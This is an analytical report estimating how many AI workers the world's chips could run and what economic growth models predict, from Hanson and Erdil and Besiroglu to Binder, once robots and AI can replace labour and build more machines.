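Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6 to show how one machine can run many conversations at once. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which take up 500 gigabytes. The chips have to read the weights from memory to write each token, but a single reading can serve every conversation in progress on the same machine. A rack of 72 chips can run several hundred conversations this way. Each conversation adds only a stored record of its own text, about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens. After the first copy of a mind, each additional copy therefore needs about 1,800 times less memory than the weights do.

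A thousand different minds would need a thousand sets of weights, but copies of one mind can share a set. This gives an owner a reason, besides the price of training, to use many copies of one lawyer instead of a varied staff. The saving shrinks if the copies learn on the job and their weights diverge.

The number of minds also shrinks if each copy has a lot to keep in mind. The record grows with the length of the text, and the chips have to read the whole record for every new token. Epoch calculated how many tokens Nvidia's newest generation of chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing, could have produced at the end of 2025 with a model like Kimi. The result was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, and 500 million with 128,000. At the speed of human thought, the same chips could run 2.4 billion minds with the shorter input but only 60 million with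 the longer one, which is closer to what a lawyer would need to keep a whole case in view.

Raw computing power is a poor guide to how fast the number of possible minds is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Why computers have not already transformed growth

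The enormous growth in computing power since the 1950s has largely not shown up in economic growth, which seems to count against treating computing power as a form of labour. Shulman replied to 80,000 Hours that until recently there was very little computing power compared with brains. An H100 does roughly as much computing as one brain, so adding ten million of them in a year to a world of eight billion brains increases total computing by about an eighth of 1 percent. Decades ago, a computer was comparable to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm, so he found it unsurprising that doubling the number of computers did not double the economy.

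According to Shulman, the computer industry's revenue has in the past doubled about once for every five doublings in the amount of computing. At that rate, a billionfold increase in computing, which is thirty doublings, would have brought six doublings of revenue, or 64 times as much. The ratio was low because computers could do only a small part of the tasks in the economy. Shulman expects it to rise from one in five to at least one to one as machines become able to do whole jobs.

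Shulman's comparison depends on the brain figure for f. If the token method is closer to the truth, the world's chips could already do the work of 280 million people, about 8 percent of the world's workforce. If those workers could do everything people do, the effect ought to be visible in growth statistics. Its absence would have to mean that today's models still lack some of the skills a job requires, which fits Shulman's other point, about the small share of tasks that computers could do. Either way, slow growth in the past is weak evidence against fast growth later, and it isn't evidence for fast growth.

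The ratio of revenue to computing is the more useful part of his answer because it can be checked as it changes. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or about 3.6 doublings. Even if its computing power had grown eightfold, each doubling of computing power would have brought 1.2 doublings of revenue. That is far more than a fifth, though Anthropic is only one company and may be taking customers from others, so its figure can't represent the whole industry.

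At one H100 per brain, matching the world's eight billion brains would take eight billion H100-equivalents, 180 times the July 2026 stock. If the stock grew 3.4-fold a year, it would reach that level in late 2030. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that would move the date to early 2032. Both dates assume that spending on chips can keep rising steeply from a level that Epoch AI put at close to 1 percent of gross world product for 2026.

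### More minds from the same chips

Better software lowers f, so a fixed stock of chips can run more minds. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The study found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Computing has become only about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, which leaves roughly a tenfold yearly gain to be explained by better software and by companies accepting thinner margins.

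If all of that came from software, each year's improvements would allow ten times as many copies of a mind at a fixed level of skill. At that rate, 4.6 million minds would become 460 million in two years with no new chips. But the study measured performance on tests, and the cost of reaching a given test score can fall faster than the cost of running a legal case. Developers also use much of the gain to make each mind better, by building larger models or letting them think for longer, which leaves less computing power for extra copies.

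So far, people have done most of the research behind these gains. If AI systems could do it, more efficient software would mean more or better researchers, who would make the software more efficient still. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether this loop would accelerate by itself without additional chips. They argue that it would begin with a large jump in the number of researchers. Epoch's count of digital workers supports this, with 7 million for OpenAI alone, compared with around 10,000 employees at all the leading AI companies.

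### When the loop accelerates

The outcome depends on a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has ever done in the field. If S is software efficiency and R is cumulative effort, then

S ∝ R^r

Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency (S) takes more work than the one before. To double S, researchers have to multiply the total research done so far (R) by 2^(1/r). At r = 1 that means doing as much research again as in the whole history of the field, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But if the researchers are themselves software on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency also doubles their number, so every doubling takes the same time.

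For other values of r they don't cancel. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and has twice the workforce, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 years |
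| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |

If r stayed at 2, software would become infinitely efficient after about 20.5 months. Some physical limit must prevent this, since any mind needs some computing, but nobody knows how many doublings away that limit is.

The number of minds can still grow when r is below 1. Software research then cannot keep up its own pace without more hardware, but if the number of chips is growing, software research magnifies that growth. In the same model, each doubling of the chips eventually brings one further doubling from software at r = 0.5, and four further doublings at r = 0.8. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore greatly affects how fast the number of minds could grow, but has very little effect on whether it grows at all.

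To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. For example, suppose efficiency triples in a year (about 1.6 doublings). If cumulative effort doubled in that year, r is 1.6, and if it quadrupled, r is 0.8. Using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, they found that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If r is above 1, they write, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

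### Experiments and training runs

One objection is that researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Experimental computing was growing very fast in the years from which anyone can estimate r. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's growth at 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers in the estimate may have come from extra chips, which a loop running on fixed hardware would not get.

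Suppose that yearly progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the amount of experimental computing. A hundred times as many researchers with the same experimental computing then make only ten times as much progress, and r has to be above 2, not 1, for the loop to accelerate. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If that reduction keeps pace with the fall in the computing each researcher needs, the threshold returns to 1. Their answer seems right for small experiments, but it is less convincing for tests of whether an idea still works in the largest models, because these tests take up most of a company's chips however efficient the software is.

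Training time is the other obstacle. A new model generation can take months to train. If a training run lasts three months, improvements that need a newly trained model can arrive at most four times a year, however fast the researchers think. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training makes the runs shorter. It can, but a company that doubles its training efficiency can either halve the length of the run or train a better model in the same time, and it can't do both in full. Other improvements, such as better tools around the model or cheaper ways of running it, don't need a new run and could continue at the researchers' own pace.

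In 2026 AI was still far from automating AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early that year, estimates that AI made research engineering at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times a few months later. If engineering is half of the work and the other half is no faster, the later speedup makes research as a whole only about 23 percent faster. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research.

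### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), the fullest survey on the growth of digital minds, defines a digital mind differently from this report, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The survey asked respondents to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. A machine could do all of a lawyer's work without being a digital mind under this definition. The survey's forecasts therefore bear on the number of minds in this report's sense only to the extent that the two definitions cover the same systems.

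In February and March 2025, 67 people answered a survey about digital minds: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

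Caviola and Saad then asked how fast digital minds' total capacity to be benefited or harmed would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the average time to match a billion humans to 89 years, even excluding respondents who answered "never".

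The early part of the median forecast is slower than hardware alone would allow. If each mind needs 10^15 operations a second, the chips of 2026 could run 4.6 million minds as soon as anyone knew how to make one. Several respondents described such an overhang, in which the computers for a large population already exist when the first mind appears. The later part, from a million minds to a billion in three years, requires a thousandfold increase. Chips growing 3.4-fold a year would supply a factor of 39, and software would have to supply the remaining factor of 25, or slightly less than a threefold gain each year. Caviola and Saad cite an Epoch estimate that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so the median forecast requires little more than existing trends continuing after the first mind appears.

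The probabilities are less reliable than the arithmetic. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and organisations that work on digital minds or AI, and they warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider the subject important. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 also varied by profession, from about 50 percent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists to 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics. The seven professional forecasters, who had the least reason to think the subject important, gave it 15 percent.

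## What growth models predict when workers can be manufactured

The number of minds the world runs depends on how many computers people build, which depends on how much output is available to spend. More minds could produce more output, which would pay for more computers. Economists have modelled a similar loop for ordinary machines since the 1950s, and with those machines each round adds less output than the last.

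### Why a fixed workforce slows everything else

Suppose an economy has the kind of production function Barnett used for wages, with exponents of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. Its factories, roads and machines are worth three years' output, and it invests a quarter of its output. This investment adds 8.3 percent to the capital each year, while 5 percent wears out, so the stock grows. But doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only 23 percent. The capital is then worth nearly five years' output, so investing a quarter of output adds just 5.1 percent a year, barely enough to replace what wears out. Growth stops near that point unless the workforce grows or technology improves.

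If investors can buy workers as well as machines, they can double both, and output doubles too. Capital never becomes large relative to output, so the next doubling is no harder than the last. Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by investing output, and labour is the only major input that isn't. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, concludes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, meaning world output growing by 30 percent a year or more, once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

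### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, changed a textbook growth model as little as he could to let machines take jobs. His production function is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while machine workers replace them. A computer costs P whether it serves as a tool or as a worker, and P keeps falling.

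Investors start buying machine workers when one earns as much as the same money would earn in ordinary computers. The owner of a computer gives up interest on the purchase price and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. If I is the interest rate and p the rate at which prices fall, the machine has to bring in

P × (I + p)

each year. Hanson has prices halve every two years, so p is about 35 percent. At 5 percent interest, a machine then has to earn 40 percent of its price a year. If a person doing the same work earns $60,000 a year, nobody buys a machine worker that costs more than about $151,000. Until the price gets that low, wages rise along with output per person, as they have in the past. Afterwards the wage follows the price of computers down.

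The growth rate of output, g, comes from the same equations:

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology and h is that of the human population. The numerator adds up the sources of growth that don't depend on output. Dividing by the denominator magnifies them, because extra output buys more capital and computers, which in turn produce more output. Once machines can do every job, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes the old α plus the old γ. Growth rises because falling computer prices have much more weight in the numerator and because the denominator shrinks.

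Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5 percent and technology growth of 1 percent. Before machine workers, the formula gives growth of 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. With them, it gives 0.1036/0.23, or 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that labour's exponent falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. The table adds two cases Hanson did not give.

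| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months |
| Every job, but computing gets only 30 percent more cost-effective a year | 35% | 24 months |
| Every job, but computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

In the last case growth is no faster than it was before machine workers arrived. Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71 percent. With returns that weak, being able to buy workers isn't enough to sustain fast growth, and nearly all of the tenfold acceleration comes from computers that keep getting cheaper. Hanson chose weak returns to be cautious, and the result is very sensitive to that choice. When he raised all three exponents by a fifth, and lowered general technology growth to keep the starting rate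 about the same, the new doubling time fell below six months.

The number of machine workers grows faster than output because each dollar buys more of them every year. In the 45 percent case, their number grows at 80 percent a year and doubles about every ten months, while the wage halves every two years.

In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage over them. If people's advantage is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. Tasks that take much longer to automate would lengthen this transition.

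### The same result with technology frozen

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give up the falling prices on which Hanson's result depends. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, hold technology and the price of computing constant. They also assume constant returns, so doubling all inputs doubles output:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

The workforce L includes AI workers, and both inputs grow by investment:

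dL/dt = s f Y / c − δ_L L

dK/dt = s (1 − f) Y − δ_K K

The saving rate s is the share of output that people invest. A fraction f of the investment goes into AI workers, who cost c dollars each, and the rest goes into other capital. The last term in each equation is what wears out. In the long run output grows fastest when f is 0.7, the same as labour's exponent, and then workers, capital and output all grow at one rate. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from the US economy of 2019, in which about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion a year. Ignoring wear, the growth rate comes to

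g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

For this to reach 30 percent a year, the cost of an AI worker must satisfy

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Carlsmith's estimate of the computing in a human brain and the price of an H100 give a c of $15,000. The growth rate is then one and a half times the saving rate s, so 30 percent growth requires s to be about 0.2. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

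If a worker cost ten times as much, or $150,000, people would have to invest their entire output to reach 30 percent growth, and a saving rate of 0.2 would give only 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at then-current prices if a brain needs 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15. The higher cost is a realistic concern because they assume that chips run at 40 percent of a high rated speed. At the efficiency that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, even 10^15 operations a second would take about four H100s, or $125,000.

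Wear also lowers the growth rate, by 19 percentage points if computers last four years and other capital wears out at 5 percent a year. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth at a saving rate of 0.2, no wear | Saving rate needed for 30%, no wear | Growth at a saving rate of 0.2, after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 0.04 | 132% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 0.20 | 11% |
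| $45,000 (with a $30,000 robot body) | 14% | 0.43 | −5% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 1.00 | −13% |

A negative figure means that a fifth of output is too little to replace the machine workers and other capital as they wear out. AI workers could still add to what people produce, but their number could not keep growing by itself. In the terms of the first section, d would be larger than b. Erdil and Besiroglu mention wear only in a footnote, where they say that a wear rate of 30 percent would double the required saving rate to 0.4. They leave out robot bodies, though they note that an industrial robot costs on the order of $100,000. They also ignore the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause.

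All of these corrections raise c, but c falls over time as computing gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years for the price of computing, so a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years. If a mind needs ten times as much computing as they thought, explosive growth would come about eight years later, provided that prices keep falling at that rate. Better software could shorten the delay. If all work needed as little computing as GPT-5 uses per token, a mind would need only about $600 worth of chips.

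### When growth itself speeds up

Growth at a constant 45 percent a year is very fast, but the doubling time never changes. In an accelerating economy, each doubling takes less time than the one before. New ideas can cause this acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once. For example, a better chip design improves every chip factory, however many there are.

To show this, Erdil and Besiroglu let technology grow too. If labour is producible, they can count AI workers as capital and write

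Y = A K^β

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

where R is spending on research. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when research spending rises, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

Suppose people double both their capital and their research spending. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β. The extra research speeds up progress until technology has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ), when harder problems have slowed progress to its old pace. Together these multiply output by 2^(λ/φ + β). If λ/φ + β is more than 1, output more than doubles, so people can invest more per unit of capital and the next doubling comes sooner. If the sum is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

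For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling research therefore eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. The corresponding number for AI software, r, is probably above 1. With a fixed human workforce, β is about 0.3, so the sum of β and λ/φ is only 0.62. Producible labour raises β to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Land or some other fixed input could lower β, but growth would still accelerate as long as β stayed above 0.68, as it does in Hanson's cautious estimate of 0.77.

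How quickly growth accelerates depends on λ and φ separately. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate rises by about 18 percent with every doubling of output. An economy that started at 30 percent a year would grow a thousandfold in about 12 years, compared with 23 years at a constant 30 percent. After 15 years the equations give infinite output, so something they leave out would have to stop the acceleration before then.

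Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. When machines took over just under 4 percent of labour's share, the doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 4 percent, the model had no steady solution and growth accelerated without limit. This can't be right for the real economy, because computers have probably taken over more than 4 percent of human work since he wrote, and growth has not accelerated like this. He used this version only to show how dramatic such models can be, and his main results assume fixed rates of technical progress.

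In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo predicts fast growth that does not accelerate. He assumes that AI can do all the work that growth depends on, and finds that output eventually grows at the same rate as the world's computing power. If AI also does the research, output grows faster than computing power, 1.32 times as fast if λ/φ is 0.32. Computing power growing at 30 percent a year would then give output growth of about 40 percent a year. That rate stays constant, and Restrepo concludes that a growth explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute."

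Restrepo's result differs from Erdil and Besiroglu's because he takes the growth of computing as given. In their model people spend a fixed share of output on AI workers, so better technology makes computing grow faster, which speeds up research. Their assumption seems more natural over decades, since richer societies can build more chip factories. Over a few years Restrepo's may be closer to the truth, because factories take time to build however much money is available.

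Output growth could also exceed 30 percent a year for a while without any lasting change in the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating 90 percent of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, even if the remaining tasks moderately limit production. If that rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year. They rely less on this argument than on the other two because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times the labour that people now put into those tasks, output could rise at most tenfold.

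### What the models leave out

Hanson ignores wear and assumes that new machines are ready the moment someone pays for them. Both simplifications affect his 45 percent less than one might expect. If a quarter of all computers wore out each year, a machine worker would have to earn 65 percent of its price a year instead of 40, and investors would wait until it cost about $93,000 instead of $151,000. That would postpone the start by about a year and a half. Afterwards the required earnings would still fall as fast as prices, so the formula would give the same growth. A fixed construction delay has a similar effect. But computer prices have to keep falling through every doubling, and Hanson simply assumes that they do.

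Erdil and Besiroglu test for delays and report only a minor reduction in growth, which is true near the 30 percent threshold. In their equations, an average delay of one year between spending money and having the finished machine lowers growth from 30 percent to 24 percent. The same delay lowers faster growth by more, from 150 percent to 82 percent. For an economy that might double every few months, construction time could matter more than the saving rate. Models of physical production represent construction time in detail.

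*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the explosive results of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu "a trivial consequence" of knife-edge assumptions about returns to scale. If the exponent on accumulable inputs is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity.

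The objection is correct about the very long run, but the economy may grow a lot before then. With technology frozen and an exponent of 0.95, growth that starts at 30 percent is still 21 percent after capital has grown a thousandfold. With an exponent of 0.77, it falls to 6 percent. The claim about minds requires many doublings but not infinitely many, so an exponent near 1 would be enough. Once new ideas enter the model, the relevant threshold is 0.68, well below 0.95. The objection would be much stronger if someone showed that the exponent is far below 1, as it could be if land or energy ran short early.

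If output includes only what people consume, a larger AI workforce can raise it only by providing more goods and services per person, which may be harder than adding both workers and consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth significantly harder if AI fails to speed up research. They reply that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. But the number of minds could grow without that much extra demand from people if the machines mainly build more machines.

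No one has seen an economy do any of this. The fastest large economy on record is China's, which grew by about 10 percent a year for a long time, and by about 15 percent at most, while copying technologies that other countries had already developed. The exponents come from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence for this reason. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they think it would be unreasonable to put the probability below 20 percent. Davidson put it at about 30 percent on the same condition.

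### Extrapolating from past eras

Another approach is to fit a curve to growth over human history and extend it forward. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did this with world population, which had grown at an increasing rate for two thousand years. Their curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The curve was a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date. A doubling would take about 30 years starting in 1960, five years starting in 2016 and six months starting at the end of 2025. Shendruk (2026) shows in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the real population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s and then fell behind. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the paper's own margin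 of error was five and a half years either way. That margin runs until 2032, but the population now grows by 1 percent a year, which is clearly too slow to match the curve.

Erdil and Besiroglu can explain why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. As long as most people lived near subsistence, more output meant more surviving children, and more people meant more ideas and more output. Labour grew slowly, through births, but this was enough for growth to accelerate. When richer people began to have fewer children, the loop broke, and growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century. On this account, workers that could be manufactured would restore the loop, because more output would again mean more labour. Most of the supporting facts were known before anyone built the model, and explanations based on institutions such as property rights could also fit them.

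The ancient figures are poor evidence. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes two ways to read the record, as one continuous acceleration or as a series of separate growth modes, each faster than the last. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) developed the second reading. According to David Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study economic output instead of population over such a long period. In his preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years.

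Because nobody measured output in the Stone Age, Hanson used a series that the economist Brad De Long had derived from population estimates by assuming a fixed relation between population growth and income. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on only two population figures, one of them a guess from genetic evidence that about ten thousand people were alive two million years ago, so his growth rate for the hunting era is rough. He also had only two earlier changes of era from which to predict a third.

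If the next change increased the growth rate by as much as the earlier ones, the preferred version gave a new doubling time of about two weeks. Another version, which fitted the data almost as well, gave doubling times from 18 days to four years. Its estimated dates for the change were 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, the first of which had already passed. Using only data up to 1900, this second version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold.

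In his paper on machine intelligence, Hanson reported a historical projection with a median date of about 2025 for when output would start doubling every one to two years, or growing by 41 to 100 percent a year. World output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates output doubles in 20 to 23 years, which is slower than the 15-year doubling time Hanson gave when he wrote, although his preferred model had industrial growth speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

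Missing a median date is only mild evidence against a forecast, since a median leaves half the probability for later. A bigger problem for the method is that it gave such different dates at about the same time. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used an argument about the supply of investment to put the fast mode roughly a century and a half away. Four days later, in his announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that history suggested a faster mode within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the growth modes paper, he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

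We can therefore learn little from past eras about when growth might change, and only slightly more about how fast it would become. The condition on c is a better test because it depends on an observable cost. If the full cost of a machine worker, including its body and replacement chips, fell well below $15,000 and growth still did not speed up, Erdil and Besiroglu's model would be wrong about something important.

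## How fast machines could build more machines

A company can quickly copy a trained AI onto a thousand existing computers. Making another thousand computers requires chip factories, power stations, mines, and the machines that build all of these. The growth models group all of this as "capital". How fast this capital could reproduce itself depends on what each part consists of and how long it takes to make.

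### Von Neumann's question

In a paper that appeared in English in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how fast an economy can grow if it produces all its own inputs and puts everything it makes back into production.

Consider an economy that makes only machines and energy, where robots count as machines. Each new machine takes 0.25 units of energy. To turn out one machine a year, a factory needs 0.8 machines at work, and to supply one unit of energy a year, a power station needs 1.2. Each machine of yearly output therefore ties up

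0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.1 machines

If the economy has 110 machines, it makes 100 new ones a year. At a wear rate of 10 percent, 11 machines break down, so the stock grows by 89, or about 81 percent a year. New machines start making more machines immediately, so the growth compounds within the year and the stock doubles in about ten months.

If half of every 100 new machines go to other uses, such as building houses, only 50 remain to replace the 11 that wear out and enlarge the stock. Growth falls to 35 percent a year, and a doubling takes about 23 months, more than twice as long as before, because the same number of machines still wear out. If people kept fewer than 11 of every 100 new machines for production, the stock would shrink.

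For many industries, the same bookkeeping takes one line:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry makes in a year. The table A contains what industries use up in making each other's goods, such as the steel in a car. D contains the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B contains the equipment each industry must have in place for each unit of yearly output. To grow at the rate g, the economy has to add gBx of new equipment. One mix of industries allows the largest g, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. In the example, this mix has 80 of the 110 machines in factories and 30 in power stations.

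### American industry without workers

Binder applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of four posts. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job in production, but that they use present methods and invent nothing.

Binder's data come mainly from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries, and Binder could use 398 of them. He combined them with official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, and added two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. In his central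 case, a $30,000 robot body replaces four full-time workers, since it works nearly all the time. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of 130 workers.

How fast machines could build more machines depends on how many hours a week they run. The table converts Binder's growth rates to doubling times, and each row adds one cost to those above it. The "wartime" column is for plants that work day and night but still stop for maintenance.

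| Costs included | Present working hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining twice as costly | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, so he puts its doubling time at roughly a year if it reinvests all its output. The bottom row uses a standard theory of saving, in which people spend part of their new wealth as they get it. That spending roughly halves the growth rate. In his August article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

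The result is similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 of them. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable, doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, with the United States at 1.3. He could not find reliable data for China, but told a reader he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

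In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from today's 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to 19.5 percent. Robot-making would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, which is why the second row of the table differs so little from the first.

Robots and computing could still turn out to be much more expensive than Binder assumes. In his own series, a tenfold increase in their cost lowers the growth rate by about 40 percent and lengthens the doubling time at wartime hours from 11 months to 18, although he writes in the August article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. An increase of that size is plausible for computing, because each server would replace about eight workers instead of 130 if it ran at the efficiency that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. Even with an 18-month doubling time, the economy would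 grow far faster than economies do now or have historically.

### What building time costs

A half-built factory has already used up steel and concrete but produces nothing. Suppose that every new machine in the two-sector example has to wait T years before it starts work. The machines that start today are then the ones ordered T years ago, when the economy was smaller, and the growth rate g has to satisfy

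g = 0.91 × e^(−gT) − 0.1

where 0.91 is the number of machines that each machine makes in a year. The table gives the resulting doubling times, with a second row for machines that are ten times as productive.

| Output of each machine per year | No delay | Half a year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 machines | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 9.1 machines | 4 weeks | 3 months | 8 months |

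Machines that are ten times as productive multiply eleven times as fast if there are no delays, but only three times as fast with a two-year delay. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, a delay slows the faster economy more.

Binder's central case assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The wait is about half the construction time because builders add materials gradually until just before the building opens. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If buildings took four years to build, making the average wait two years, the economy would still double in about 17 months at wartime hours. The series doesn't include time spent waiting for permits. In the third part, which gives each industry its own delay, Binder assumes that the automated economy spends no time on regulation and that robot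 crews match the fastest construction on record.

### Giving up fossil fuels

Oil is the one raw material that would run short early. Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover another 1,500 billion. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines by present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five would use at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. When a reader pointed out that factories can already make oil from coal or gas, Binder replied that the limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. Metals matter less. Copper ore contains a quarter as much copper as it did in 1900, and that share would keep falling, but even if all the main metals became costlier to mine, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02.

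Replacing fossil fuels slows growth because solar and nuclear power need more equipment for each unit of energy. In the two-sector example, if a unit of energy took 4 machines instead of 1.2, growth would fall from 81 percent a year to 46. Binder's figures for the whole economy are similar. At wartime hours, and before accounting for construction delays, growth is 79 percent a year with fossil fuels, 50 percent with nuclear power, and 45 percent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030.

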